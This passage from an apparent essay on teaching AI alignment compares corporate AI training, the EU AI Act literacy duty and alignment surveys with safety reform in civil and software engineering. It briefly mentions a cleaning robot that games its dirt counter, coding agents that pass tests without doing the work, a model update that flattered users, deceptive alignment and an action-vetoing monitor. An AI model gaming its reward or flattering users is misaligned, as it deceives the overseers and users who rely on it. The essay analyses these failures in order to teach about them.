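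The threat-modelling workshops are a better candidate. Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could be harmed or cause harm, and then choosing defences. Microsoft made the method part of its security process and mentions it alongside defences against prompt injection, so the workshops may be mainly about attackers. Engineers who learn how an attacker could make an agent misbehave won't necessarily consider how it might misbehave on its own. But Microsoft also lists loss of control among the risks of agents, and a good workshop could easily cover both kinds of misbehaviour.

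The machine learning programme reached fewer people than its total attendance. It held more than 45 sessions, with an average audience of around 90, and someone who went to ten sessions may be counted ten times.

Microsoft's engineers may learn more from having their work checked than from any course. In the year to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also offers customers a tool that turns a written policy for an agent into repeatable tests, and tools that examine an agent's final results and each step it took. This oversight is real but depends on whoever writes the policy. A team that never thought of a robot dumping its dirt would not write a rule against it, so the tests would not catch it.

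Green objected to ethics teaching because engineers who notice a problem often can't do anything about it. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which should help a little, but employees still have to recognise a problem before they can report it.

### One question on a form

Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, organisations voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. The OECD (2025) analysed the first reports, which came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. In its reporting form, the OECD asks each organisation whether and how it trains relevant staff in its governance policies and risk management.

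Google (2025) replied that its teams receive training in its AI principles and in safety and security practices, both general and specific to machine learning. It didn't say which teams receive the training, how long it lasts, or whether it is mandatory. The safety training specific to machine learning could be an afternoon on reward hacking or a checklist for filtering out harmful text. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published the following February, covers governance, testing and launch reviews but not staff training. It mentions training millions of people in digital skills, but that training is for the public, like the company's crash course in machine learning.

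Some people at Google clearly understand the problem well. When the company gave its Chrome browser an agent that can act on websites, it added a separate model that reviews each proposed action and vetoes those that don't match what the user wanted. The agent also needs a person's confirmation before it buys anything or posts on social media. Google's framework for its most advanced models also covers deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides aims its developers did not intend. These examples don't show how far the knowledge has spread within the company. The engineers who built the reviewing model may know far more about bad objectives than colleagues who tune a recommender system.

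The same applies to companies whose main business is frontier models. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with the company's Preparedness Framework, which grades models by what they can do and requires safeguards for those that score "High". A framework like this governs models, so a company could follow it even if no engineer outside its expert safety team had heard of specification failure.

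Even a full answer to the OECD's question might not show whether a company teaches the need for alignment, because the question is about the organisation's own policies. A company that had taught every engineer to fill in its launch checklist could truthfully answer yes. Microsoft reports that an OECD-led group has been developing a second version of the form, with new topics such as agents. The group could easily add a question about whether the people who choose a system's objectives learn how those objectives can fail.

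The training at Microsoft and Google gets no grade on the scale used for university courses, because neither company's account of it includes a syllabus, an exercise or a test result. Smaller employers may well do less, since the OECD found that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced ways of managing risk. Most people who train in machine learning won't work at Microsoft or Google.

### The EU's literacy duty

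Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, but Article 4 of the EU AI Act is law. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. According to SAIG's guide to the original article, both had to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The duty took effect on 2 February 2025 and covered every kind of AI system, from chatbots that edit text to programs that decide who gets credit.

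The duty did not last long in that form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to replace it with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament wanted to keep an obligation. It voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for amendments that would require providers to help improve their staff's AI literacy, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

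The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is closer to the Parliament's position. Companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

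The European Union said it relaxed the duty because a strict one didn't suit every type of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. That is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts, but the amendment relaxes the duty equally for a company that trains models, where a misunderstanding about objectives could affect every customer.

Even the original article was a weak tool for teaching alignment, because it didn't list what staff should know. The regulation's preamble describes literacy as the skills for making informed decisions about deploying AI, and suggests two frameworks that the authorities could use to promote literacy. The frameworks were written for citizens in general and for primary and secondary schools, rather than for people who design rewards.

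Article 4 also requires companies to take into account their staff's technical knowledge and education. This is sensible, since a machine learning engineer doesn't need to be taught what a neural network is, but it lets an employer assume that the engineer's degree covered the risks. If the university left it to the employer to explain bad objectives, the engineer may never be taught about them.

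The duty could do more for the people who supervise AI systems, since it covers anyone who operates or uses a system on the company's behalf. A short course might be enough to teach the cleaning robot's overseer to check the floor as well as the dirt counter. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and such a course could be one of them. However, the Act's specific rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and Lewis Silkin notes that the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems.

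### Who knows the terms

Field's survey of 111 AI experts also shows how many knew the terms well. Respondents rated their familiarity with each term on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Field gives figures for two groups, and the middle column below is the remainder.

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
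|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. An engineer can do excellent work without hearing of coherent extrapolated volition, so the 77% is no cause for alarm. The first two rows matter more for ordinary practice.

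Field's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the figure at only 21%, but that is the share who claimed to know the concept at least fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term.

The survey is also a poor guide to working engineers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only 16% worked in industry, which is at most 18 people, too few to draw conclusions about the profession. Even for the whole sample, the 33% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which doesn't account for the nine in ten who didn't reply.

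### Knowing the problem without its name

More people may understand these ideas than recognise the terms. Field asked respondents whether drives for self-preservation and control would emerge on their own in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Although only 37% knew even a little about the term, 51% agreed with the prediction. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% (51 − 37) agreed without knowing the term.

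Part of the difficulty is that the problem has several names. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the value alignment problem is also called "AI alignment" and "agent alignment". It analyses the problem using the principal–agent framework from economics, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. Anyone who has watched salespeople chase a bonus at the company's expense knows the basic problem, even if they would tick "Never heard of it" for every term in the table.

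People can also overestimate how well they know alignment. Several Stanford lectures have used "alignment" to mean a group of training methods, so a researcher who fine-tunes chatbots could honestly claim to know alignment well without ever having considered that the reward might be wrong. Field asked people to rate their own knowledge and didn't test it. Both figures could therefore be too high, the 33% as a measure of ignorance and the 47% as a measure of understanding.

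A better survey would avoid alignment terminology. It could show engineers the cleaning robot's rising reward curve and ask what they would check before selling the robot. Engineers who said they would check whether the room was clean would understand the problem, whatever they called it.

### Who thinks it matters

The research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers about the alignment problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a highly capable system will pursue the objective people gave it even when they really wanted something else. They then answered three questions about the problem. Field describes the 10% response rate in the smaller survey as in line with the rate in this one.

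- Is it an important problem? 41% called it very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field.
- How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? 36% said harder and 21% much harder.
- How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? Respondents did not generally think it more valuable.

The survey explained the argument first, so it measures what researchers think of the problem, not whether they already knew about it. That 54% called the problem at least very important is a good reason to include it in a core course. Someone can support an hour of teaching without believing that alignment deserves more research than everything else, so the answers to the last question don't count against including it. They do make it harder to argue that universities should steer their best students into the subject.

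Field found even broader agreement on a related question, with 77% saying that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because people can exaggerate a real risk.

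Opinions on oversight are more worrying, with 35% of respondents agreeing that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) knew it that well, so the 15% is about four people. The 26 probably included most of the safety researchers, nearly all of whom rejected the statement and would have done so whatever a course had taught them.

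Other links between knowledge and opinion were weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, including one by Russell. They found Russell's the most convincing, but no passage clearly changed what people believed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of teaching, but the result suggests that sceptics don't disagree merely because they haven't heard the argument.

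The form of the material may matter too. Field cites Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI researchers and found that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. That is a reason to teach with an exercise in which the student's own model cheats, rather than with an essay on superintelligence.

Both surveys also came out before April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Since then, many engineers have started working with coding agents, and some will have seen an agent pass the tests without doing the job. A survey today might find that more engineers know the problem from experience, whether or not they know the term for it.

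## How safety and ethics entered civil engineering training

Civil engineering, the field Russell wants AI to imitate, took most of a century to make safety and ethics a formal part of its training. Fatal bridge collapses prompted some of the reforms, but others had more mundane causes, such as bad maps and rigid accreditation rules.

Four different things pushed engineers towards safer work:

- technical content, meaning better methods that universities taught
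- design codes, which set loads and safety margins that engineers had to respect even if they didn't know the reasons
- accreditation, which told universities what their graduates must be able to do
- legal liability, which made people answer for their work and later included licences that a state could take away

Liability is by far the oldest way of making builders care about safety. *Professional Regulation*, a short history by the US National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, from about 1800 BC. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to be put to death. This penalty gave builders a strong reason to build safely, but it didn't teach them how.

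### The Quebec Bridge

On 29 August 1907 the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River, killing 75 of the 86 people working on it. The next day the Canadian government appointed three engineers to investigate, and their findings appear in the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908).

One finding was about the load calculations. A large bridge has to carry its own weight, which the designer can't know before deciding how much steel to use. Designers therefore guess the weight, size the parts, work out what those parts weigh, and repeat until the two figures agree. Suppose a bridge must carry 100 tonnes of traffic and needs half a tonne of steel for every tonne it carries, including its own steel. A designer who starts by guessing 60 tonnes of steel gets these results:

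| Round | Steel assumed | Load designed for | Steel needed | True load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 160 | 80 | 180 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 90 | 190 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 90 | 190 | 95 | 195 | 2.6% |

The figures settle at 100 tonnes of steel and a load of 200 tonnes. The designers of the Quebec Bridge mostly stopped after the first round. That might have been good enough for an ordinary bridge, because experience supplies a good first guess, but nobody had built a bridge like this one. P. L. Szlapka, who designed it for the Phoenix Bridge Company, was confident in his estimate, and his office was busy. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer for the bridge's owner, approved the figures. By early 1905, before any of the bridge had been erected, either man could have calculated the weight of one main section to within about 2%.

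Cooper discovered the error in February 1906, from a report on the steel. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7–10%, decided that the bridge was still safe, and let the work continue.

Safety margins exist to absorb mistakes of this size. If a part fails at a stress of 36 units and the rules limit it to 18, a 10% increase brings the stress to 19.8 and the part holds. But the specifications for the Quebec Bridge allowed higher stresses than any used before, and the Royal Commission noted that everyone involved had accepted them without protest.

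The load error was serious enough to condemn the bridge by itself, but the bridge fell mainly because the large lower beams near one pier buckled. The bars holding their plates together were too weak. The commissioners blamed errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, and expressly ruled out neglect of duty, a wish to save money and a lack of common professional knowledge. They added that nobody yet knew enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. An ethics course would probably have done little to improve those calculations, and tests on large columns would have helped much more.

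### Who could stop the work?

The last three days are a better argument for teaching about responsibility. According to the Royal Commission, they went like this:

- On 27 August, inspectors measured a lower beam whose bend had grown by more than an inch in about a week. The foreman said he would stop adding to the bridge until he had advice. An inspector wrote to Cooper in New York, then set off to see him.
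- On 28 August, the foreman changed his mind and carried on. E. A. Hoare, the owner's chief engineer, had the power to stop him but didn't use it.
- At 12.16 p.m. on 29 August, Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load. He thought work had already stopped.
- At about 3 p.m., Phoenix's chief engineer found the telegram and decided to wait for the inspector. After the inspector arrived, they put off the decision until morning, almost at the minute the bridge fell.

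Hoare had authority but not enough technical knowledge. He told Cooper that a halt would be bad for morale and might lose them the workforce for the season. Cooper had the knowledge, but he was nearly seventy, in poor health and over 800 km away, and he never visited while the steelwork was going up. A government engineer was supposed to approve every plan, but his department treated Cooper's signature as final, as Cooper had wanted. When someone suggested that another engineer review his work, Cooper refused because it would make him a subordinate, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse*.

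Good training could even keep an engineer from recognizing danger. The commissioners called Phoenix's engineer on the site well trained and clear-headed. He knew how carefully his superiors had done the calculations and that the stresses should still be far below the maximum, so he argued that the beam must have been bent from the start. Meanwhile, in Pennsylvania, Szlapka calculated that some rivets were already at their maximum permitted stress, but his office still approved continuing the work.

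The commissioners thought nothing done after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but better judgement might have saved the workers. Clearing the bridge required only someone on site with the authority to order it and the confidence to trust the measurements over the calculations.

### The iron ring

Canadian engineering graduates can attend a private ceremony, the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, where they accept an obligation to uphold the profession's ideals and receive a ring for the little finger of the working hand. The original rings, made by patients, were iron because engineers knew the material well, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Iron Ring*. They did not come from the wreck of the Quebec Bridge, a popular legend that Engineers Geoscientists Manitoba's *Iron Ring Ceremony* calls a myth. Skulepedia suggests that people may have been confused by a custom of attaching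 a relic, such as a bolt from the bridge, to a chain that participants hold. This is plausible, but Skulepedia is a student wiki and therefore weak evidence.

The ceremony is less closely tied to the 1907 bridge collapse than the legend implies. The Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer* traces the ritual to the collapse, but the next date in its timeline is 1922, when a Professor Haultain gave a speech. Rudyard Kipling wrote the text in 1923, and the first ceremonies took place in 1925. The founders may well have had the collapse in mind, but the 15 years between it and the speech make it doubtful that the collapse alone prompted them.

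Engineers can receive the ring without being tested on whether they can recognise a dangerous bridge, and it does not license them to practise. It could still make them more willing to speak up, and the failure to do so was part of what went wrong at Quebec.

### Licences

In 1907, Wyoming became the first US state to require engineers to register. It issued its first licence on 8 August, three weeks before the Quebec Bridge collapsed, according to ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, so the collapse did not prompt the law.

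According to NSPE, Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, kept receiving inaccurate maps with applications for water rights because untrained people were doing the surveying. ASCE Texas Section mentions mining permits instead of water rights, but also blames applicants with no engineering background. In response, Johnston and some colleagues wrote a bill requiring anyone who claimed to be an engineer or land surveyor to register with a state board.

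Other states followed slowly at first, and only three had copied Wyoming by the end of 1917, according to an article in Engineering and Science. NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure* counts 28 states with such laws in 1934 and 17 more that passed them between 1935 and 1940. Montana was the last, in 1947. Engineers had campaigned for these laws since at least the early 1920s, both for the public's sake and for their own. David Steinman, who founded NSPE, promoted licensing as the best way for engineers to raise their standing.

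Texas was one of the 17. On 18 March 1937 a gas leak blew up a school in New London and killed nearly 300 pupils and teachers. The governor signed an engineering licensing law on 28 May. People believed that poor engineering was partly to blame and pressed for a law, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, which summarises state archives. But TSPE, the Texas engineers' society, says it had campaigned for a bill since its founding in 1936. The explosion therefore probably sped up the law's passage but did not give rise to the idea.

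Texas also became the first state to require a warning smell in natural gas, according to ASCE Texas Section's *New London School Explosion*. This rule addressed the cause of the explosion much more directly than licensing engineers did, because people can smell a leak whether or not a licensed engineer designed the pipes.

The Texas licensing law also did little for engineering education at first. The state judged applicants on their education and experience, and did not require them to pass an exam or hold an approved degree until 1992, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. By then it had also exempted most engineers employed by private industry, which had lobbied for the change in 1965. About 28% of US engineers are licensed, according to NSPE. The share is higher in civil engineering, where the law often requires a licensed engineer to approve the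 plans.

### A bridge that met its specification

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. In the official investigation, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind (quoted in Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*).

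The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had correctly determined that the static force of the wind, its steady push, couldn't knock the bridge over, but they hadn't checked what would happen if the deck moved. Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering* explains the mechanism, torsional flutter. A cable slipped at the middle of the bridge, and the deck began to twist. The twisting changed the angle at which the wind met the sides of the deck, so the deck took more energy from the wind and twisted further.

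The calculation left out the kind of force that endangered the bridge, so a bigger safety margin against a steady wind would not have been a reliable defence. This is much closer to a specification failure than Quebec was, because the bridge passed the test its designers set, but that test did not cover everything the bridge had to survive.

The investigators found that engineers understood aerodynamic forces poorly and proposed a technical remedy, testing models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels. According to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state transport department WSDOT, they named the bridge's "excessive flexibility" as the principal cause. They blamed no one in particular, because the whole profession had missed the problem. Excell's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, drawing on a magazine of the time, recounts that wind had damaged suspension bridges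 before, but engineers had assumed that only shorter, lighter ones were at risk.

Of the cases here, this one has the clearest link between a disaster and what engineers needed to learn. But not all the new knowledge came from the collapse, because researchers at the University of Washington were already testing a model of the bridge when it fell. Teachers have also often taught the case badly, and a student can easily remember the collapse but learn the wrong reason for it. Many teachers have used the film of the collapse to illustrate resonance, in which regular pushes build up a swing, but according to Structure magazine, the wind at the site doesn't fit that account.

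### When public safety came first

American engineering societies wrote their first codes of ethics in the 1910s, mostly about how to treat clients and fellow engineers. The electrical engineers' code of 1912 made protecting the client's or employer's interests an engineer's first professional obligation. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a code in 1914 that covered fees, advertising and competition for work, but not public safety. It discouraged members from reviewing another engineer's work for the same client without that engineer's knowledge, although the Quebec Bridge had badly needed an independent review.

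Engineering codes of ethics gradually gave safety more weight. In 1947 the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, which later became ABET, published a code that asked engineers to have due regard for public safety. In 1974 it told them to hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount". ASCE put the same rule into a code that took effect in 1977.

The difference between the 1912 and 1977 codes matters when a client wants to save money by leaving out a support. An engineer could argue under the 1912 code that loyalty to the client came first, but the 1977 code requires the engineer to put the people below first. ASCE made that change 70 years after the Quebec Bridge collapsed, so the collapse is not a convincing explanation for it.

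### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed during a dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the state appeal court's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988).

The cause of the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse is simple enough for a first-year student to understand. Linda Hall Library's *Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2024) reproduces diagrams of the connection as planned and as built. In the original plan, long rods hung from the ceiling and passed through the upper walkway to the lower one. If each walkway puts a load of P on a rod, the nut under the upper walkway carries P, because it holds up only that walkway. The builders instead used two sets of shorter rods and hung the lower walkway from the upper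 one, so the nut under the upper walkway had to carry both loads, or 2P.

Even the original plan fell short of the city's building code, and the change made it far worse. Hoke (2011) explains that the connections were close to failing under the walkways' own weight. Unlike at Tacoma, engineers already had the knowledge and rules they needed, but nobody had checked the connection properly.

Missouri's licensing board began proceedings over the Hyatt Regency disaster in 1984 against the engineers Daniel Duncan and Jack Gillum, and their firm. The hearing lasted 27 days and produced 442 pages of findings, according to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*. The board revoked both engineers' licences in January 1986 for gross negligence, and they lost their appeal in 1988. One of their arguments was that no single shortcoming amounted to gross negligence. The court rejected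 this, which matters for large projects because several small omissions can easily cause a disaster.

One of the two belonged to ASCE, where the conduct committee and the board disagreed about how much he was to blame. ASCE (2007) recounts that the committee thought his seal on the drawings made him responsible for every part of the structural design, and recommended expelling him. The board instead called him "vicariously responsible", found no gross negligence, and suspended him for three years. An engineer suspended from a society can keep working, but one who loses a state licence can't legally take charge of engineering work in that state.

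Lecturers have made good use of the case. The teaching pack from Texas A&M University (2017) includes the rod details, a chronology, the people involved and two professional codes. A class can calculate the load on the connection and then discuss who should have checked it.

### Ethics as a required outcome

The accreditor, ABET, made every US engineering degree teach ethics, which none of these events had done. Its older engineering criteria mostly covered what universities provided, such as how much mathematics, science and design students took. By the mid-1980s ABET also expected programmes to give students an understanding of the profession's ethics, but this was a small item in a long list.

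ABET adopted Engineering Criteria 2000 in the late 1990s and applied it to all programmes from 2001. The new criteria focused on what graduates could do, and one of the 11 outcomes was "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". The criteria also listed ethics, health and safety among the constraints that students might have to consider in a major design project. Engineering departments now had to show ABET that their students were learning ethics, so they could no longer leave the subject to interested lecturers.

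Universities and employers had pressed for the new criteria because the old ones were too rigid and left graduates short of skills such as communication and teamwork. Ethics became a required outcome as part of this overhaul, not in response to a bridge collapse.

The ethics requirement in Engineering Criteria 2000 also did not specify a course, a number of hours or a particular case, so a department could meet it with a few lectures in the final-year design project. The criteria that ABET introduced for 2019–20 require more than understanding, since graduates must be able to recognise ethical responsibilities and make informed judgements.

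### Did disasters cause the reforms?

| Reform | Disaster usually linked to it | Other likely causes | Evidence that the disaster caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's licensing law, 1907 | None | Inaccurate maps | None |
| Canadian ritual, 1925 | Quebec, 18 years earlier | Haultain's speech | Weak |
| Texas licensing law, 1937 | New London, 71 days earlier | An existing campaign, and laws in other states | Strong for the timing, weak for the idea |
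| Wind-tunnel tests for suspension bridges, 1940s | Tacoma Narrows | Research already under way | Strong |
| Public safety first in ASCE's code, 1977 | None in particular | The 1974 model code | Weak |
| Ethics as a degree outcome, 2001 | None | Complaints about rigid criteria | None |

Design codes are harder to place in the table because they developed gradually. Some engineers credit the Quebec collapse with helping to create two US standards bodies, one for state highways in 1914 and one for steel construction in 1921. The growth of motor traffic would probably have led to the highway body anyway. Written rules for bridges also existed before the collapse. Cooper had published general specifications for iron and steel bridges, according to Engineers Ireland, before he approved unusually high stresses at Quebec.

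Of the four routes, liability came first, by thousands of years. Technical teaching and written design rules were both well established by 1907. Accreditation of US engineering degrees began only in the 1930s, and it took decades more for ethics to become a clear requirement.

Disasters are most strongly linked to reform where investigators found a specific gap that someone could fill quickly, as with wind tunnels and the smell in natural gas. The links are much weaker for ethics. Licensing laws can be used to test the general claim that disasters drove reform, because the states passed them over a period of 40 years. If disasters were the main cause, the states that suffered the worst ones should have acted soon afterward, and the others should have acted later. Texas did pass its law soon after the school explosion there, but at least 28 states had already passed theirs.

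## How they entered software engineering training, and what carries over to machine learning

The standard disaster case in software engineering is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients, three of whom died, between June 1985 and January 1987. Lecturers still teach the case, but it did not lead to licensing like that in civil engineering. Texas tried such licensing in 1998, but the national exam that followed attracted so few candidates that it ended in 2019. Secure programming spread much further without any licence.

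### Eight seconds in Tyler

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to give two kinds of treatment. For tumours near the skin, it fired a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient.

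Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986:

- The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons.
- The software began setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
- Before the eight seconds were up, the operator moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen.
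- The part of the program that controlled the turntable used the corrected letter. The part that controlled the beam had already stopped checking for corrections, so it kept the X-ray settings.
- The screen showed the right prescription and "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads of radiation, but he probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much.

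The beam also overwhelmed the machine's dose sensors, so the display showed an underdose. The only explanation on the screen was "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manual didn't cover. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault. AECL's engineers could do so only after Hager told them to type faster.

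Correcting this fault would not have made the machine safe. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because of a different mistake. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain counter was not zero. It added 1 to the counter on every pass, but the counter could hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button on one of those passes. AECL repaired this by giving the counter a fixed value other than zero.

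### Blown fuses in Chicago

The older Therac-20 had the Tyler fault too. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using the machine, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways. It was only a nuisance because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL had left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

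AECL's other failures had little to do with programming skill:

- One person wrote the software over several years, with very little documentation.
- A safety analysis in 1983 left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.
- After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.
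- In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima clinic, which had reported an earlier injury, that there had apparently been no similar cases. It knew about Hamilton, and a patient in Georgia had already sued.

AECL trusted its calculations over reports from the people using the machine, much as Phoenix's engineer at Quebec trusted the stress figures over a visibly bent beam. The operator in Tyler had the authority to stop the treatment, but her only measure of the dose was wrong. An overseer who checks the cleaning robot by reading its dirt counter is in the same position.

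The case is less useful for teaching about wrong objectives. AECL had the right objective but programmed it badly, which Leveson and Turner considered unusual. Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software had come from flawed requirements, and that many people still wrongly believed software was safe if it met its requirements. Those accidents are much closer to specification failures, so a lecturer using the Therac-25 to introduce alignment would need to add one of them.

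### Stopping the story in April 1986

A Royal Commission investigated the Quebec Bridge collapse, but Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together what happened from lawsuits and regulators' records. They also published a simplified version of the faulty code, so lecturers can show students the mistake as well as the company's response.

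Huff and Brown (2004), in *Integrating Ethics Into a Computing Curriculum*, explain that this combination works well because students who see that the technical and ethical problems are connected are more likely to treat ethics as part of their job. In class, they stop the story in April 1986, just after the second Tyler accident, and ask students to plan a response as a developer at AECL. Students who only fix the editing fault then learn about the death in Yakima.

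A historical case can also make the people involved look more careless than they were. Huff and Brown argue that programmers in the 1970s understood race conditions poorly, so it is anachronistic to blame AECL's programmers for mishandling them, though the company was still responsible for many other safety errors. In *Lab*, a Stanford lab by Creel, Troccoli and Zelenski, students have to decide how to divide the responsibility for the deaths.

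These examples show how lecturers teach the case, but not how many students learn it. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson was still calling for computer scientists to get a better education in engineering for safety.

### Codes of ethics

Computing had rules of conduct before the Therac-25. ACM issued guidelines in 1966 and adopted codes in 1972, 1992 and 2018. The 1992 code replaced rules about specific technologies with broad principles, because the technologies could go out of date, according to *Making a Positive Impact* (2016), an article on the update by ACM's ethics committee. ACM also put less emphasis on monitoring its members and more on educating them. Broad principles last longer, but a member who wants to avoid harm must still learn elsewhere how to check a reward function.

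ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published a joint code for software engineers in 1999. An earlier draft began with duties concerning the product, but the final version began with duties to the public. The American Society of Civil Engineers had put public safety first in 1977.

The joint code, which is still on the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page, has one clause that comes close to alignment. Under that clause, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. Safety is a separate condition, so meeting the specification is not enough. Another clause requires specifications to satisfy the users' requirements. An engineer who followed both clauses would not approve the robot that dumps its dirt.

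ACM (2018) updated its own code to reflect advances in computing and its spread through society. The new version calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. This is a strong standard for AI developers, but ACM can't enforce it on nonmembers. Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force that wrote the joint code, described a debate over whether even that code was a legal document or one meant to inspire good practice.

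### Texas licenses software engineers

Leveson and Turner predicted in 1993 that more accidents like the Therac-25's would make certification of software engineers inevitable. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline in which people could get a licence.

The board's motives are not entirely clear. Speed (1999), the board's former executive director, wrote in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that the board wanted to prevent hardship for software engineers, since Texas law restricted the title "engineer". When an ACM panel asked the board's representatives about its motives, they said they wanted to ensure public safety.

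The rules did more to regulate titles than to make software safe. Because no exam existed yet, applicants needed nine references and at least 16 years of engineering experience, or 12 if they had an accredited engineering degree. But full-time employees who worked only on their employer's own products didn't need a licence as long as they didn't call themselves engineers outside the company. If AECL had been in Texas, this exemption would probably have covered the Therac-25's programmer.

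The board had asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society for help with an exam. ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999, and in June 2000 ACM left the two societies' joint committee because it thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column defending the 1999 decision, says the main reason was that no test could establish that someone would write safe programs, since "we do not have building codes for programs."

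Some of ACM's advisers wanted to help with licensing because they thought it was coming anyway, and some hoped it would make the field mature. Most feared that ACM's involvement would falsely reassure people that somebody knew how to guarantee safe software.

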